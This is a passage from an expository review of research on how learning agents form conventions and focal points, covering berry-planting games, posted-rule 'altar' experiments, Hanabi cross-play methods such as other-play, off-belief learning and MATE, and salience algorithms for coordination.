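p = 5 × 10⁻⁶ × b,

where *b* is the number of berries of the same colour on the whole map. If the players turn an equal mix of three colours into a single colour, every berry ripens three times as fast.

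Suppose that half of the players prefer red and half prefer green, and that a player gets a reward of 2 for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. The table compares their rewards if they share the harvest equally and eat whatever ripens. The ripening rate with a single colour is set to 1.

| Berries on the map | Player who prefers red | Player who prefers green |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mix | 0.44 | 0.44 |
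| All red | 2 | 1 |
| All green | 1 | 2 |
| All blue | 1 | 1 |

All players gain when everyone plants the same colour, even if it isn't the one they prefer, but they disagree about which colour to plant. Planting itself also earns nothing, so each player would rather eat while the others plant.

In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) studied both problems in a larger version with 24 agents, five colours and 685 berry plants. When four equal groups preferred different colours, they kept replanting one another's berries and made little progress towards any one colour. When all the agents preferred the same colour, they still stopped planting once it covered about 58 per cent of the plants, because by then eating brought more reward.

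The researchers then made one colour at a time brighter than the rest. With four equal groups, brightness determined which colour took over, although a bright berry was worth no more than a dull one. These agents repeat actions that were rewarded before and do not reason about what others will find prominent. Köster and colleagues link the effect to how image-processing networks add up their inputs. A salient feature can therefore determine which convention forms without the layered expectations in Lewis's account.

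### The altar

In *Altared Environments* (2024), Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues added a posted rule to the sixteen-player game in the form of an altar, a three-by-three patch of tiles in the centre of the map that shows a red berry. Each agent has a memory slot that starts empty. When the agent steps on the altar, the slot stores the image, which becomes part of the agent's observations.

Eight agents preferred red and eight preferred green. Any agent could zap another, which cost the target 10 points. Players took on the colour of the berry they had last planted, and sometimes turned grey after eating until they planted again. Others could therefore recognise players who had planted the wrong colour, as well as those who were not planting at all. The three conditions differed in what the agent doing the zapping received:

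| Condition | Altar | For zapping a red player | For zapping any other player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free sanctioning | No | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden rule | No | −10 | +10 |
| Altar | Yes | −10 | +10 |

The agents started with no information linking the altar to these rewards. Trivedi and colleagues expected them to learn this link first, then to zap the right players, and finally to plant red to avoid being zapped. Each agent learned separately with PPO, in episodes of 2,000 steps.

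With free sanctioning, no colour became dominant. In both the hidden-rule and altar conditions, agents reached a monoculture of more than 95 per cent. Agents with the altar reached it sooner and earned more throughout training, although the researchers report rewards only as curves. By training iteration 400, most agents with the altar had stopped free-riding or planting other colours, while several under the hidden rule had not. Mistaken zaps became rarer in both conditions. Correct zaps increased with the altar, whereas agents under the hidden rule largely stopped zapping.

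The rewards alone were thus enough to turn the map red. The altar sped up learning and kept enforcement going after the map had turned red, when agents are most tempted to stop planting.

This is quite different from a focal point in Schelling's sense, because an agent does not need to expect anyone else to follow the altar. It gets 10 points for zapping a green player whatever the other agents do, as much as for eating five of its favourite berries.

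It is also uncertain whether the agents read the altar. It always showed red and the payments always favoured red, so an agent could have learned to zap anyone who wasn't red without using its memory slot. The altar also added a patch of red to the middle of the map, and in the experiment by Köster, McKee and colleagues, making a colour more conspicuous was enough to establish it. Changing both the altar and the payments to green would be a better test, because agents that had learned to consult the altar should switch quickly. Trivedi and colleagues leave altars that change or are unreliable to future work.

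### Finding out which authority counts

The altar is based on a theory of law that Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast published in 2012. In their theory, a "classification institution", such as a chief, a council of elders or a court, determines which behaviour in a group is punishable. Ordinary members do the punishing, which deters bad behaviour only if enough of them punish the same things.

Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Modules*, express this in terms of payoffs. If *u* is what a player earns in the original game and *v* is the cost of the sanctions that others impose, the player ends up with

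u′ = u − v.

In a prisoner's dilemma where a lone defector gets 3 instead of the 2 for cooperating, a sanction worth more than 1 removes the gain from defecting. But many punishment schemes could do this, and the players must settle on the same one. An institution can help by classifying which actions to punish, if its classifications form a correlated equilibrium of the punishment game, so that nobody gains by punishing according to a different standard. The posted rule's effect depends on whether players expect each other to follow it, and the group could just as well ignore it. A newcomer therefore has to learn whether the others treat an institution as authoritative.

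Sarkar and colleagues tested this with agents based on the language model GPT-4. In a simulated farming community called Skymeadow, one or more chieftains announce which fruit everyone should harvest. The researchers programmed the existing residents to follow fixed policies and told a newcomer only to "be a good citizen". Residents punish by criticising one another's choice of fruit.

Some newcomers had a "normative module". Before acting, these agents predicted whether the community and each chieftain would criticise each option. They then used the weighted majority algorithm to give more weight to chieftains whose classifications matched the community's. In its basic form, the algorithm reduces a source's weight after each wrong prediction. If each mistake halves the weight, a chieftain who is wrong four times keeps one-sixteenth of it.

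In the first experiment, the only chieftain called for apples, but the residents picked another fruit and criticised anyone who obeyed. In one exchange, the residents invoked the elders' teachings about diversity and then all harvested bananas. The newcomer with the module still picked apples when it had a single resident to learn from, more often when there were more kinds of fruit, but it almost never did with five residents. A newcomer without the module kept picking a high proportion of apples even when nobody else did.

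The second experiment had several chieftains, and all the residents followed the same one. The newcomer with the module made at least 90 per cent of its harvests in line with that chieftain, while the newcomer without it often failed to settle on the right fruit, especially when there were few residents. Sarkar and colleagues ran each setting three times.

Language models may thus obey an official-sounding announcement unless their designers direct their attention to what the group does. Newcomers could have been copying their neighbours or avoiding criticism, and the experiments cannot distinguish the two because residents who picked a fruit also criticised those who did not. A test in which residents picked bananas without criticising anyone would separate these explanations.

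### Learning rules that nobody enforces

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, removed punishment altogether. Their agents assume that everyone else knows one shared set of rules and mostly follows it. When another agent passes up an apple it could easily have taken, the learner becomes more confident that a rule forbids taking it, according to

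P(rule | action) ∝ P(action | rule) × P(rule).

Suppose a learner starts with a 10 per cent probability that the rule exists. It assigns an agent a 90 per cent chance of leaving the apple if the rule exists and a 50 per cent chance otherwise. After the learner sees five apples left alone, its probability that the rule exists rises to about 68 per cent. The learner assumes that all the agents share the same rule, so it can combine observations of different agents.

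In the main experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents who followed five rules about apples, property, cleaning a river and paying the cleaner. It considered 68 possible rules. After 300 steps it had accepted 83 per cent of the real ones on average, whereas learning by trial and error can take millions of steps. But only 32 per cent of the rules it accepted were real. For example, learners concluded that they must not move when the river was more than 55 per cent dirty. Nobody had moved then because regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty.

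These agents obeyed because their designers built in a penalty for breaking any rule the agents believed existed. The experiment therefore shows how assuming that rules are shared can help an agent learn them, but it does not explain why a self-interested agent would comply. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that a real sanction is both evidence that a rule exists and a reason to follow it.

### Taking turns at the river

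Agents can also coordinate around an event in their environment when there is no notice or rule about who should act. In Clean Up, five players earn points by collecting apples from an orchard, but the apples grow only if someone cleans a river some distance away. With the settings that Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, used for artificial agents, the chance that an apple regrows at each step is

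0.03 × (0.32 − F) / 0.32,

where F is the share of the river that is polluted. The chance is 3 per cent with a clean river, 1.5 per cent when the river is 16 per cent polluted, and zero from 32 per cent upwards. A player cannot clean and eat at the same time, so everyone would like the others to do the cleaning.

The players could share the cleaning by taking turns or by each looking after a stretch of the river. Hughes and colleagues compared 120 people with 120 trained agents per condition, all playing in groups of five. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour and could see how much each of the others had cleaned recently. In the anonymous condition, the other players looked alike, and people saw no record of the others' cleaning, while agents received a very noisy one.

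The agents also had a built-in concern for reputation. If *c* is an agent's recent cleaning and *c̄* is the group average, its reward changes by

−α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0),

with α about 2.7 and β about 0.18. Falling behind the group therefore costs about fifteen times as much as cleaning more than the others by the same amount.

People and agents both cleaned more, earned more and took turns more often when they were identifiable than when they were anonymous. They also overlapped more in the river, so they were not dividing it into territories. Groups that took turns more often tended to earn more. The difference in turn-taking between the two conditions was much clearer among agents, with an F statistic of 758 compared with 29 for people.

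Hughes and colleagues explain why both groups took turns by redefining a focal point as the equilibrium that a population can learn most easily. When a cleaner leaves the river and returns to the orchard, pollution soon builds up and the apples thin out unless someone else goes. A player in the orchard can observe this sequence repeatedly and learn that another player's return is a good time to leave. Territories are harder to discover because agents explore at random early in training, and five of them are very unlikely to stay in five separate stretches of river long enough to learn that this works. People don't move at random, but video games may have taught them to explore the whole map, which would also make territories harder to discover.

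Under this definition, prominence still depends on who is playing, as Schelling argued, but players need not form expectations about each other's expectations. The definition sensibly implies that none of the five coloured cards is focal, because no colour is easier to learn than another. It also fits the brightness experiment, in which the researchers changed how conspicuous each option was.

In Clean Up, the explanation for turn-taking was proposed after the result, and the experiment did not vary the suggested signal, a player's return from the river. Players could see this in both conditions, so it alone cannot explain why they took turns more often when they were identifiable. The record of recent cleaning is another possible cue. It shows whose turn it is, and the agents' concern for reputation leads those who have cleaned less to go back to the river. Researchers could test the two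 cues by hiding either the record or the returning players. They could also start each agent in its own stretch of river, which should make territories easier to learn.

### Expectations, punishment or easier learning

A posted rule might work because each agent expects the others to follow it, because breaking it brings punishment, or because it makes a good pattern of behaviour easier to discover. The altar experiment included only some of the comparisons that would separate these explanations:

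| Explanation | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Paid and unpaid zapping, with no altar | Red took over only with payments |
| Easier learning | Paid zapping with and without an altar | Agents learned faster with the altar |
| Easier learning from the content of the rule | A red altar and one with a meaningless picture | Not run |
| Naming a colour is enough | An altar and no altar, with unpaid zapping | Not run |
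| Expectations | An altar that all the agents can see and one that only a few can see | Not run |

The last comparison matters because a rule that works through expectations should be much less useful to an agent whose partners cannot see it. If the altar only helps an agent work out which zaps will be rewarded, the agent should benefit even when no other agent can see it.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) provide more direct evidence that rules can help agents learn. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, they trained agents to forage among 24 types of berry, one of which was poisonous. An ordinary berry was worth 4 points, but 100 steps after eating the poisonous one, an agent began to get only 1 point per berry. The delay made it hard to identify the cause. In one condition, eating the poisonous berry changed the colour in which other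 agents saw the eater. They could then punish it, which earned the punisher a net 15 points and took 35 from the offender.

In another condition, a second, harmless berry was also taboo. This "silly rule" contained no information about the poison, yet agents learned to punish and comply faster and more reliably, and did better in the middle stages of training. The researchers suggest that the extra rule gave agents more practice at recognising and punishing offenders. Each correct punishment still lowered the group's total score by 20 points.

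*Punish and Voice* (2013) comes closer to separating a stated norm from the penalty for breaking it. In its public-good game, human participants could punish one another, send messages, or do both. Punishment increased cooperation when participants combined it with a message about the norm. Such messages can affect both what people expect and what they think is right, so even this design does not isolate a focal point.

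### Outdated and harmful rules

A group may have good reason to follow a poor rule. If the altar indicated blue berries, which no agent prefers, everyone would get a payoff of 1 by complying, compared with an average of 1.5 if all the berries were red. Both are better than the 0.44 from an equal mix. An agent that began planting red alone would slow the ripening of the blue berries without creating many red ones. With other payoffs, a rule can leave everyone worse off than having no rule. Some of the recommendations to human players would have done this if everyone had followed them.

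No one has yet tested an altar that becomes outdated. If the rewards began to favour green while the altar still showed red, agents that relied on the altar would lose 10 points each time they zapped a green player, which would give them a reason to stop. If the agents punished one another without rewards from the designers, the old rule could last longer, because each agent might keep enforcing it as long as it expected the others to.

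Other experiments suggest that both kinds of failure are possible. The language-model newcomer without a normative module kept obeying a chieftain whom everyone else ignored. In one of the berry experiments by Köster and colleagues, the players' mix of tastes changed randomly between episodes, but the agents did not learn to switch to the colour that suited the current group.

Useful rules can also disappear while pointless ones spread. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan simulated generations of agents, with newcomers replacing those that died. A ban on picking apples where few were left survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Duties such as cleaning the river died out even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because newcomers had few chances to see anyone perform them. When three agents started without rules, they converged on a shared set, but many served no purpose.

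*The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (2023) warns that robots that learn norms from text could keep outdated ones in circulation. Children's stories from twenty years ago, for example, may contain ideas about parenting that people have since abandoned. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that rules need to be stable enough for people to predict what others will punish, but also open to change. A recognised institution can provide both. When a legislature makes seat belts compulsory, people can adjust to the new law without having to agree again on who makes the laws. To benefit similarly, artificial agents would have to learn to check the current rule instead of memorising it, and they have no reason to do so if an altar always shows red.

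## Tests with independently trained agents

The fishing boats and the berry planters worked only with partners from their own training run. Agents from separate runs may gain nothing from a signal that helped both groups, because each run can give the signal a different meaning.

Suppose two radios share a channel and both see a coin toss. As before, a radio earns 1 for transmitting alone, 0 for staying quiet and −1 for a collision. In one training run, the first radio learns to transmit on heads and the second on tails. In another run, they learn the reverse. Each radio averages 0.5 with its own partner. A test then pairs the first radio from one run with the second radio from another. If both runs learned the same convention, each radio still averages 0.5. If they learned opposite conventions, both radios transmit on one side of the coin and stay quiet on the other, so each averages −0.5.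 When the two conventions are equally likely, the average over many pairings is 0, the same as if each radio ignored the coin and transmitted at random half the time.

Giving the signal more values makes results vary less from pair to pair, but the average is still 0. If the signal has ten values, and each run randomly assigns each value to one of its two radios, most mixed pairs will fit together on about half of the values.

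*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) reports this kind of failure in a small game. Alice sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and can turn a light bulb on or leave it off. Bob sees only the bulb and guesses the animal. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can also give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for a safe reward of 1 point.

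The researchers trained agents in ten separate self-play runs and then paired every Alice with every Bob. The agents had all learned to use the bulb, but in some runs "on" meant cat and in others it meant dog. About half of the pairings scored 10 and the rest scored −10. The average was about 0, which is less than the 1 Alice could have had by ending the game at once. Unlike the coin, the bulb is something Alice controls and can use to tell Bob what he doesn't know, but its meaning is just as arbitrary. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) uses "conventions" in Lewis's sense for the regularities that self-play agents acquire.

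### Other-play and the lever game

In 2020, Hu and colleagues introduced a training method called other-play, which removes the reward for conventions of this kind. Self-play looks for the two policies π¹ and π² that earn the most together, which means maximising J(π¹, π²). Other-play instead maximises

E_φ [J(π¹, φ(π²))],

where φ is a symmetry of the game picked at random, and φ(π²) is the partner's policy after the relabelling. In the game with five coloured cards, a partner who always picks green becomes one who always picks purple in some episodes and blue in others. An agent that always picks green then matches one time in five, so training no longer favours the habit. In practice, the program gives each agent its own random relabelling at the start of every episode.

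The lever game shows what can remain without these habits. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. If the reward is 1 for every lever, their average reward can be no higher than 0.1. Hu and colleagues lowered the reward for one lever to 0.9.

| Both players choose | Chance of matching | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the ten levers at random | 1/10 | 0.099 |
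| One of the nine levers that pay 1 | 1/9 | 0.111 |
| The lever that pays 0.9 | 1 | 0.900 |

The unique lever would remain the best choice for strangers as long as its payoff was above 0.111. It is like the odd block in Bacharach's theory, except that it stands out because of its payoff. In 30 training runs, other-play agents settled on this lever and scored 0.9 with both familiar and unfamiliar partners. Self-play agents scored 1 with their own partners but failed with unfamiliar ones. Self-play never settles on the unique lever because two agents who can agree during training will prefer a lever with a payoff of 1.

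Level-k reasoning also fails here if level-0 players pick at random. With such a partner, choosing a lever worth 1 earns 0.1 on average and choosing the unique lever earns 0.09, so a level-1 player avoids the only lever that strangers could agree on. Hu and colleagues tried level-k reasoning, cognitive hierarchies and training with a population of partners before settling on other-play. In a more complex game, none of the earlier methods produced agents that could work with partners from other training runs, and the researchers remark that all of them would necessarily fail with the levers too.

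Other-play discards the labels that Schelling's respondents relied on, because Hu and colleagues assume that the players share no context that would give labels a meaning. Without that context, Grand Central Station would stand out no more than any street corner. The 0.9 lever can still serve as a focal point because its payoff is part of the game. The assumption is reasonable for two programs that start from random behaviour, but it is a drawback if the partners do understand the same labels, since an agent trained on shuffled labels learns to ignore them.

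Hu and colleagues also argue that other-play is the best learning rule for designers who can agree on an algorithm but not on labels. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, show that this is not quite right, because several incompatible policies can be equally good by the standard of other-play. Suppose two players are rewarded only if they pull the same lever, and the reward is 1 for either of the first two levers and 0.5 for the third. They average 0.5 if both pull the third lever, and also if each picks at random between the first two. But if one player follows the first policy and the other follows the second, they never match. Treutlein and colleagues add a rule for breaking such ties and prove that the extended method is optimal. They conclude, however, that the label-free problem is the wrong formalisation,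 since zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

### Hanabi and the conventions that remain

Much of the evidence about these methods comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. The deck has five colours, with cards ranked from 1 to 5. The players try to play each colour in ascending order, and a perfect game scores 25. A player can use one of a limited number of tokens to give a hint, which identifies every card of one colour or one rank in the partner's hand. Swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, so Hu and colleagues added other-play to a self-play algorithm called SAD by shuffling the colours during training. They trained twelve agents with each method. In some versions the agents also had to predict which of their own cards were playable.

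| Training method | Score with own partner | Score across runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are nearly identical despite the difference in the last column. One SAD agent used a hint of a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-play prevents this code because the code depends on one colour. However, one of the other-play agents learned to use a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card", which other-play does not prevent because shuffling the colours does not affect a rule that treats them all alike.

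Hu and colleagues designed off-belief learning to prevent this second kind of code as well, without needing a list of the game's symmetries. An agent interprets its partner's past moves as if they came from some fixed policy π₀, but plans as if everyone will follow the new policy π₁ from now on. If π₀ chooses at random, a lit bulb gives Bob no information about the pet, because a random Alice would light it as often for a cat as for a dog. Removing the barrier still lets him see the pet, so Alice learns to give up 5 to remove it, and the pair earns 5 whether or not its members trained together. A level-1 Alice would expect Bob to keep guessing at random even after seeing the pet, so she would end the game for 1.

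Repeating the procedure with π₁ in place of π₀ lets agents draw simple inferences from one another's choices. In Hanabi, agents that made no such inferences scored 20.92 with the partners they trained with and 20.85 with agents from other training runs. After four rounds of training, the scores were 24.10 and 23.76. Other-play agents with the same type of network scored 24.14 and 21.77.

Hu and colleagues also paired these agents with two bots trained by other methods. One bot mainly used hints about rank to tell its partner what to play, and the other used hints about colour.

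| Training method | Across its own runs | With the rank bot | With the colour bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 |
| Off-belief learning, four rounds | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |

Other-play agents worked well with one another partly because their training consistently led them to use rank hints, and the rank bot was one of the other-play agents. A good cross-play score between runs of one program may therefore reflect a habit the program tends to produce. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) addresses this problem by examining how robust such algorithms are to implementation details.

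A simpler method is to reward agents for randomness while they learn. Most policy-gradient algorithms, including PPO, already give a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its choices. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, made the bonus much larger and then had the trained agents always take the action they had come to consider most probable. They illustrate the idea with a game in which both players receive the same payoff:

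| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Second** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Third** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Agents trained in self-play settle on the first or second action, earning 2 with their training partners but averaging 0 with partners from other runs. Against a partner who chooses each of the three actions equally often, the first and second actions each average 1/3, while the third earns 1. A large entropy bonus keeps partners' choices close to even for long enough that every run comes to favour the third action.

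Forkel and colleagues prove that when the bonus exceeds some finite size, an idealised version of training reaches the same policy from every starting point, and that this policy respects all the game's symmetries. In two-player Hanabi, increasing the weight of the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, while the self-play score hardly changed. With five players and a weight of 0.08, the cross-play score rose from 0.32 to 21.27.

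But the policy that every run agrees on can be poor. When the penalty for revealing the pet is 8 instead of 3 in their version of the game with Alice and Bob, the best safe policy is still to reveal it and guess correctly, for a total of 2. Agents with a large bonus instead learn to end the game for 1, because a Bob who acts partly at random might waste information that carried such a large penalty. The method would also fail in the lever game, because a partner who chooses almost at random makes the levers worth 1 slightly more attractive than the unique one. Strangers would then match one time in nine at best. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn effectively.

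None of these three methods can solve the game with five cards that pay the same. Other-play removes the habit of picking green but gives the agents no other way to choose. Off-belief learning requires players to take turns, and when two players choose at once it is the same as self-play. The designers could impose an order, but a second player who assumes that the first chose at random still has no reason to prefer any card. Benintendi and colleagues tried entropy weights of up to 100,000 and never got a cross-play score above chance. To beat chance, the agents need some information that arises after they meet.

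### Rewarding agents for looking at the same things

Lee and colleagues, in *Joint Attention for Multi-Agent Coordination and Social Learning*, used attention to help agents learn together. Each of their agents has a network that produces an attention map, a grid of weights showing how strongly it relies on each part of the scene. At every step, the agents receive an extra reward

r = −Σ JSD(Aʲ ‖ Aᵏ),

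where Aʲ and Aᵏ are the maps of agents *j* and *k*, and the sum runs over all pairs. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when two maps are identical and grows as they diverge. Early in training the maps are mostly noise, so the researchers gave this reward no weight at first and increased it gradually.

One task was a stag hunt on a grid. A berry was worth 1 point to the agent that collected it, and a stag was worth 5 points to each of two agents that caught it together. Only agents with the attention reward learned to hunt stags, while the others collected berries. The attention reward also helped agents gather at a common landmark. It made no difference in a coin-collecting game, because agents could do well by taking whatever was nearest.

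Lee and colleagues suggest that the reward makes exploration easier. Two agents that act at random rarely attack the same stag at the same moment, but they are more likely to do so if both are attending to it. Shared attention, like the altar, helps agents find a good pattern faster. The researchers tested the agents in changed surroundings but not with partners from other runs.

Benintendi and colleagues ran that test with the card game. Agents trained with the attention reward always matched their own partners, but matched partners from other runs only at chance level. Changing the weight of the reward by three orders of magnitude made no difference. Each pair can earn the whole reward with a private code.

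### Following a partner's attention

Benintendi and colleagues' own method is MATE, short for "Mutual Attention for zero-shot TEaming". It lets each agent see its partner's attention, trains both to attend to objects, and uses other-play to stop them from agreeing on a card in advance. For two agents, an episode of training goes as follows:

1. The program gives each agent its own random relabelling of the scene, as in other-play.
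2. At each step, an agent receives its relabelled view together with its partner's attention map from the previous step. The program translates the map, so that attention to a given card appears on that same card in the receiver's view.
3. The agent chooses an action and produces a new attention map, which its partner will see at the next step.
4. After the episode, the program undoes the relabelling and adds up how much attention each agent gave to each object.
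5. It compares each agent's attention with what its partner was looking at then and would look at later. The further the two differ, the larger the penalty.
6. PPO updates the network to increase the reward from the game and reduce the penalty.

The comparison in the fifth step gives more weight to what the partner will look at soon. Each object gets a weight of η^δ, where δ is the number of steps until the partner next looks at it and η was 0.9 in the card game. If Bob is looking at green now and will look at purple from the next step onwards, green gets a weight of 1 and purple 0.9. After the program scales these to add up to 1, Alice's target is to give 53 per cent of her attention to green and 47 per cent to purple. In symbols, the penalty averages

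−Σ_e q(e) log p(e)

over steps and agents, where q(e) is the target for object *e* and p(e) is the share of attention that the agent gave it.

In the Card Alignment Game, each agent has seven steps to deliberate before privately picking one of five coloured cards. Without the attention maps, an agent would see only the cards and whether it is time to decide, so it would have no information about its partner's intentions.

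Benintendi and colleagues trained 48 runs of each method. MATE agents scored 0.823 ± 0.010 (one standard error) at matching partners from other runs and 0.872 ± 0.008 at matching their own partners, where chance is 0.2. The attention maps show the two agents gradually converging on one card and then choosing it. With partners from other runs, they still failed more than one time in six, even though they had seven steps to agree and only five cards to choose from.

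The researchers then removed each component in turn. Without other-play, agents matched their own partners every time but matched strangers only at the rate of chance, because they could again learn to favour a particular card. When the agents could not see their partner's attention, they scored at chance with any partner, as they did with other-play alone. Without the penalty that ties attention to objects, they still exchanged maps but scored at chance.

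This last result is the most informative. Other-play alone could not have succeeded in this game because it gave agents no basis for choosing, so MATE's lead over it was expected. But agents trained without the object penalty had the same access to their partner's attention as those trained with the full method, and they could not use it. Seeing where a partner is looking is apparently not enough if training gives the agents no common way to respond.

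The method resembles what strangers at a card table do, except that a person infers attention from another person's eyes, while a MATE agent receives an attention map taken directly from its partner's network. Every partner in the tests also came from the same training program, so the agents shared a procedure for agreeing on a card, although they had no prior agreement about which card to choose.

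### Foraging and cooking

Level-Based Foraging is one of two harder tasks in which the agents have other things to do. Two agents move around a 12-by-12 grid with eight apples, and can collect an apple only if both load it together. Benintendi and colleagues halved the usual time limit to 50 steps, so that agents who headed for different apples would lose much of the episode. Across twelve runs, agents trained with ordinary PPO averaged 0.356 ± 0.057 with their training partners and 0.229 ± 0.068 with partners from other runs. MATE agents scored 0.460 ± 0.002 and 0.446 ± 0.003, respectively. The improvement with partners from other runs is about three times its standard error, and MATE also raised the score with training partners. Other-play alone narrowed the gap between the two scores but lowered the score with training partners. Its agents tended to attend to their own surroundings and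 did not commit to the same apple in time.

The other task was a kitchen from OvercookedV2, a cooking game in which two agents prepare and deliver soup. Only one of them can see the recipe, so the other has to infer it from the ingredients its partner carries. These are the scores with partners from other runs:

| Method | Cross-play score |
|---|---|
| PPO | 104.2 ± 17.8 |
| Other-play | 116.8 ± 10.9 |
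| PPO with high entropy | 125.3 ± 14.4 |
| MATE | 132.2 ± 3.0 |

MATE has the highest average, but it leads high-entropy training by 7 points, half of the latter's standard error. Even its lead over ordinary PPO is only about one and a half standard errors. MATE does appear more consistent across pairings, but its agents scored lower with their own partners than PPO agents did, at 143.3 ± 1.4 compared with 167.6 ± 8.3.

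Shared attention has little chance to help in the kitchen. Each agent sees 50 cells around itself, and the researchers passed on the partner's attention only for cells that both agents could see, so that the attention map would not reveal the recipe. The two views overlapped in an average of 262 of 400 steps, usually by about 11 cells. In one episode, the informed agent returned to the pot with an ingredient that identified the recipe, and the other agent's attention shifted to the ingredient while both could briefly see it.

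Earlier researchers had reported a cross-play score of only 47 ± 15.2 for other-play in this kitchen. Benintendi and colleagues attribute their higher score to a change in what the agents see. The original views were tied to a fixed map of the kitchen, and agents formed conventions about particular positions even when the ingredients were shuffled. Centring each view on the agent removed many of these conventions. Designers who use other-play, with or without attention, therefore have to anticipate which features agents might use to form private conventions.

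MATE also needs a detector that identifies the relevant objects during training. Cards, apples and cooking pots are easy to list, but in settings where the relevant objects are less obvious, the detector would determine which things can become focal points. Benintendi and colleagues did not test the agents with human partners.

### Partners with better and worse conventions

All of these methods try to keep agents from forming arbitrary conventions before they meet, but often a partner already has one. A cook joining a kitchen, for example, will find an established division of labour, which may not be the best one for the team. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) train agents to find out whether such a partner can switch to a better convention.

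The ConventionPlay method has three stages. It first trains a group of agents in separate self-play runs, pairs them all with one another, and groups them by convention according to which agents work well together. It then trains a second group of agents, each of which learns to follow several of these conventions but never all of them. The final agent trains with both groups. Some of its partners never change their convention, while others will switch if it gives them a reason, and it cannot tell at first which kind of partner it has.

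Suppose an agent plays 20 rounds with a partner, scoring 1 point per round when they match on convention A and 0.5 when they match on B. The partner starts with B. If the agent follows at once, it scores 10. If it insists on A for the first four rounds, it scores nothing in those rounds. It then finishes with 16 if the partner switches to A, or 8 if the partner never switches and the agent returns to B. Trying A is worthwhile if the chance that the partner will switch is above one in four.

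Sriraman and colleagues tested their agents in a game like this with eight actions, in a task where two agents had to meet at one of six landmarks, and in a simulated workshop with five ways of building an object. The table shows results when every convention had a different value. Scores run from 0 to 100, but many partners could not have scored 100 with any agent. The comparison column gives the score of the best existing method in each case.

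| Task | Partner | Best existing method | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | Fixed | 37.4 | 36.6 |
| Matching actions | Flexible | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| Meeting at a landmark | Fixed | 56.5 | 60.6 |
| Meeting at a landmark | Flexible | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Workshop | Fixed | 44.3 | 44.7 |
| Workshop | Flexible | 14.5 | 53.7 |

The largest gain came in the workshop, where agents trained by other methods often waited for each other to commit to a plan, and an agent that takes the lead ends the wait. With a partner fixed on the least valuable action in the matching game, ConventionPlay agents tried alternatives for three to six rounds before conforming, while most others conformed within three. Sriraman and colleagues report that this usually lowered scores with fixed partners by up to 5 per cent. The loss was somewhat larger in a version of the workshop where only some conventions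 differed in value, with ConventionPlay scoring 74.3 and the best existing method 81.3.

Many of the flexible partners in these tests came from the same procedure that produced the training partners, which would favour ConventionPlay. But when the conventions differed in value, it also had the highest scores with flexible partners that the researchers programmed by hand. The researchers told the program how many conventions to look for, and there were never more than eight. It would be harder to apply the method to Hanabi, where a pair of agents can have separate conventions for many different situations.

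Agents that are told a convention in advance don't need to discover it. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave written Hanabi conventions, of the kind human players use, to language models that write and revise their own game-playing programs. These programs did better than earlier methods when paired with a bot they had not trained with. The coding agents also achieved the best results so far on OvercookedV2 and Yokai without any stated conventions, although they had tested their programs only in self-play. Unlike a network that starts from random behaviour, a language model has already learned from a great deal of human writing, so two language models may share the kind of background that made Grand Central Station obvious to Schelling's students.

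## Cues shared between machines and people

Before language models, researchers who wanted a machine to make the same choices as a person had to write rules it could use to calculate how prominent each option was.

In the 1990s, Fenster, Kraus and Rosenschein developed algorithms for robots that had to meet at the same object without communicating. The algorithms looked for four properties in objects: *uniqueness* (being the only one with some feature), *uniqueness complement* (being the only one without some feature), *centrality* (lying in the middle of the set) and *extremeness* (being, for example, the tallest or shortest).

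Suppose two robots must meet at one of five crates in a row. A simple version of the method gives a crate one point each for being the only one of its colour (uniqueness), the only one without handles (the complement of uniqueness), in the middle of the row (centrality), and the tallest or shortest (extremeness).

| Crate, from left to right | Colour | Handle | Height | Properties | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
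| A | White | Yes | 50 cm | None | 0 |
| B | White | Yes | 30 cm | Shortest | 1 |
| C | Grey | Yes | 50 cm | In the middle | 1 |
| D | Grey | No | 90 cm | Only one without a handle, tallest | 2 |
| E | Yellow | Yes | 50 cm | Only yellow one | 1 |

Both robots go to crate D because it is the only crate without a handle, whichever end a robot starts from. A rule such as "go to crate 2" would send them to different places if one robot numbered the crates from the left and the other from the right.

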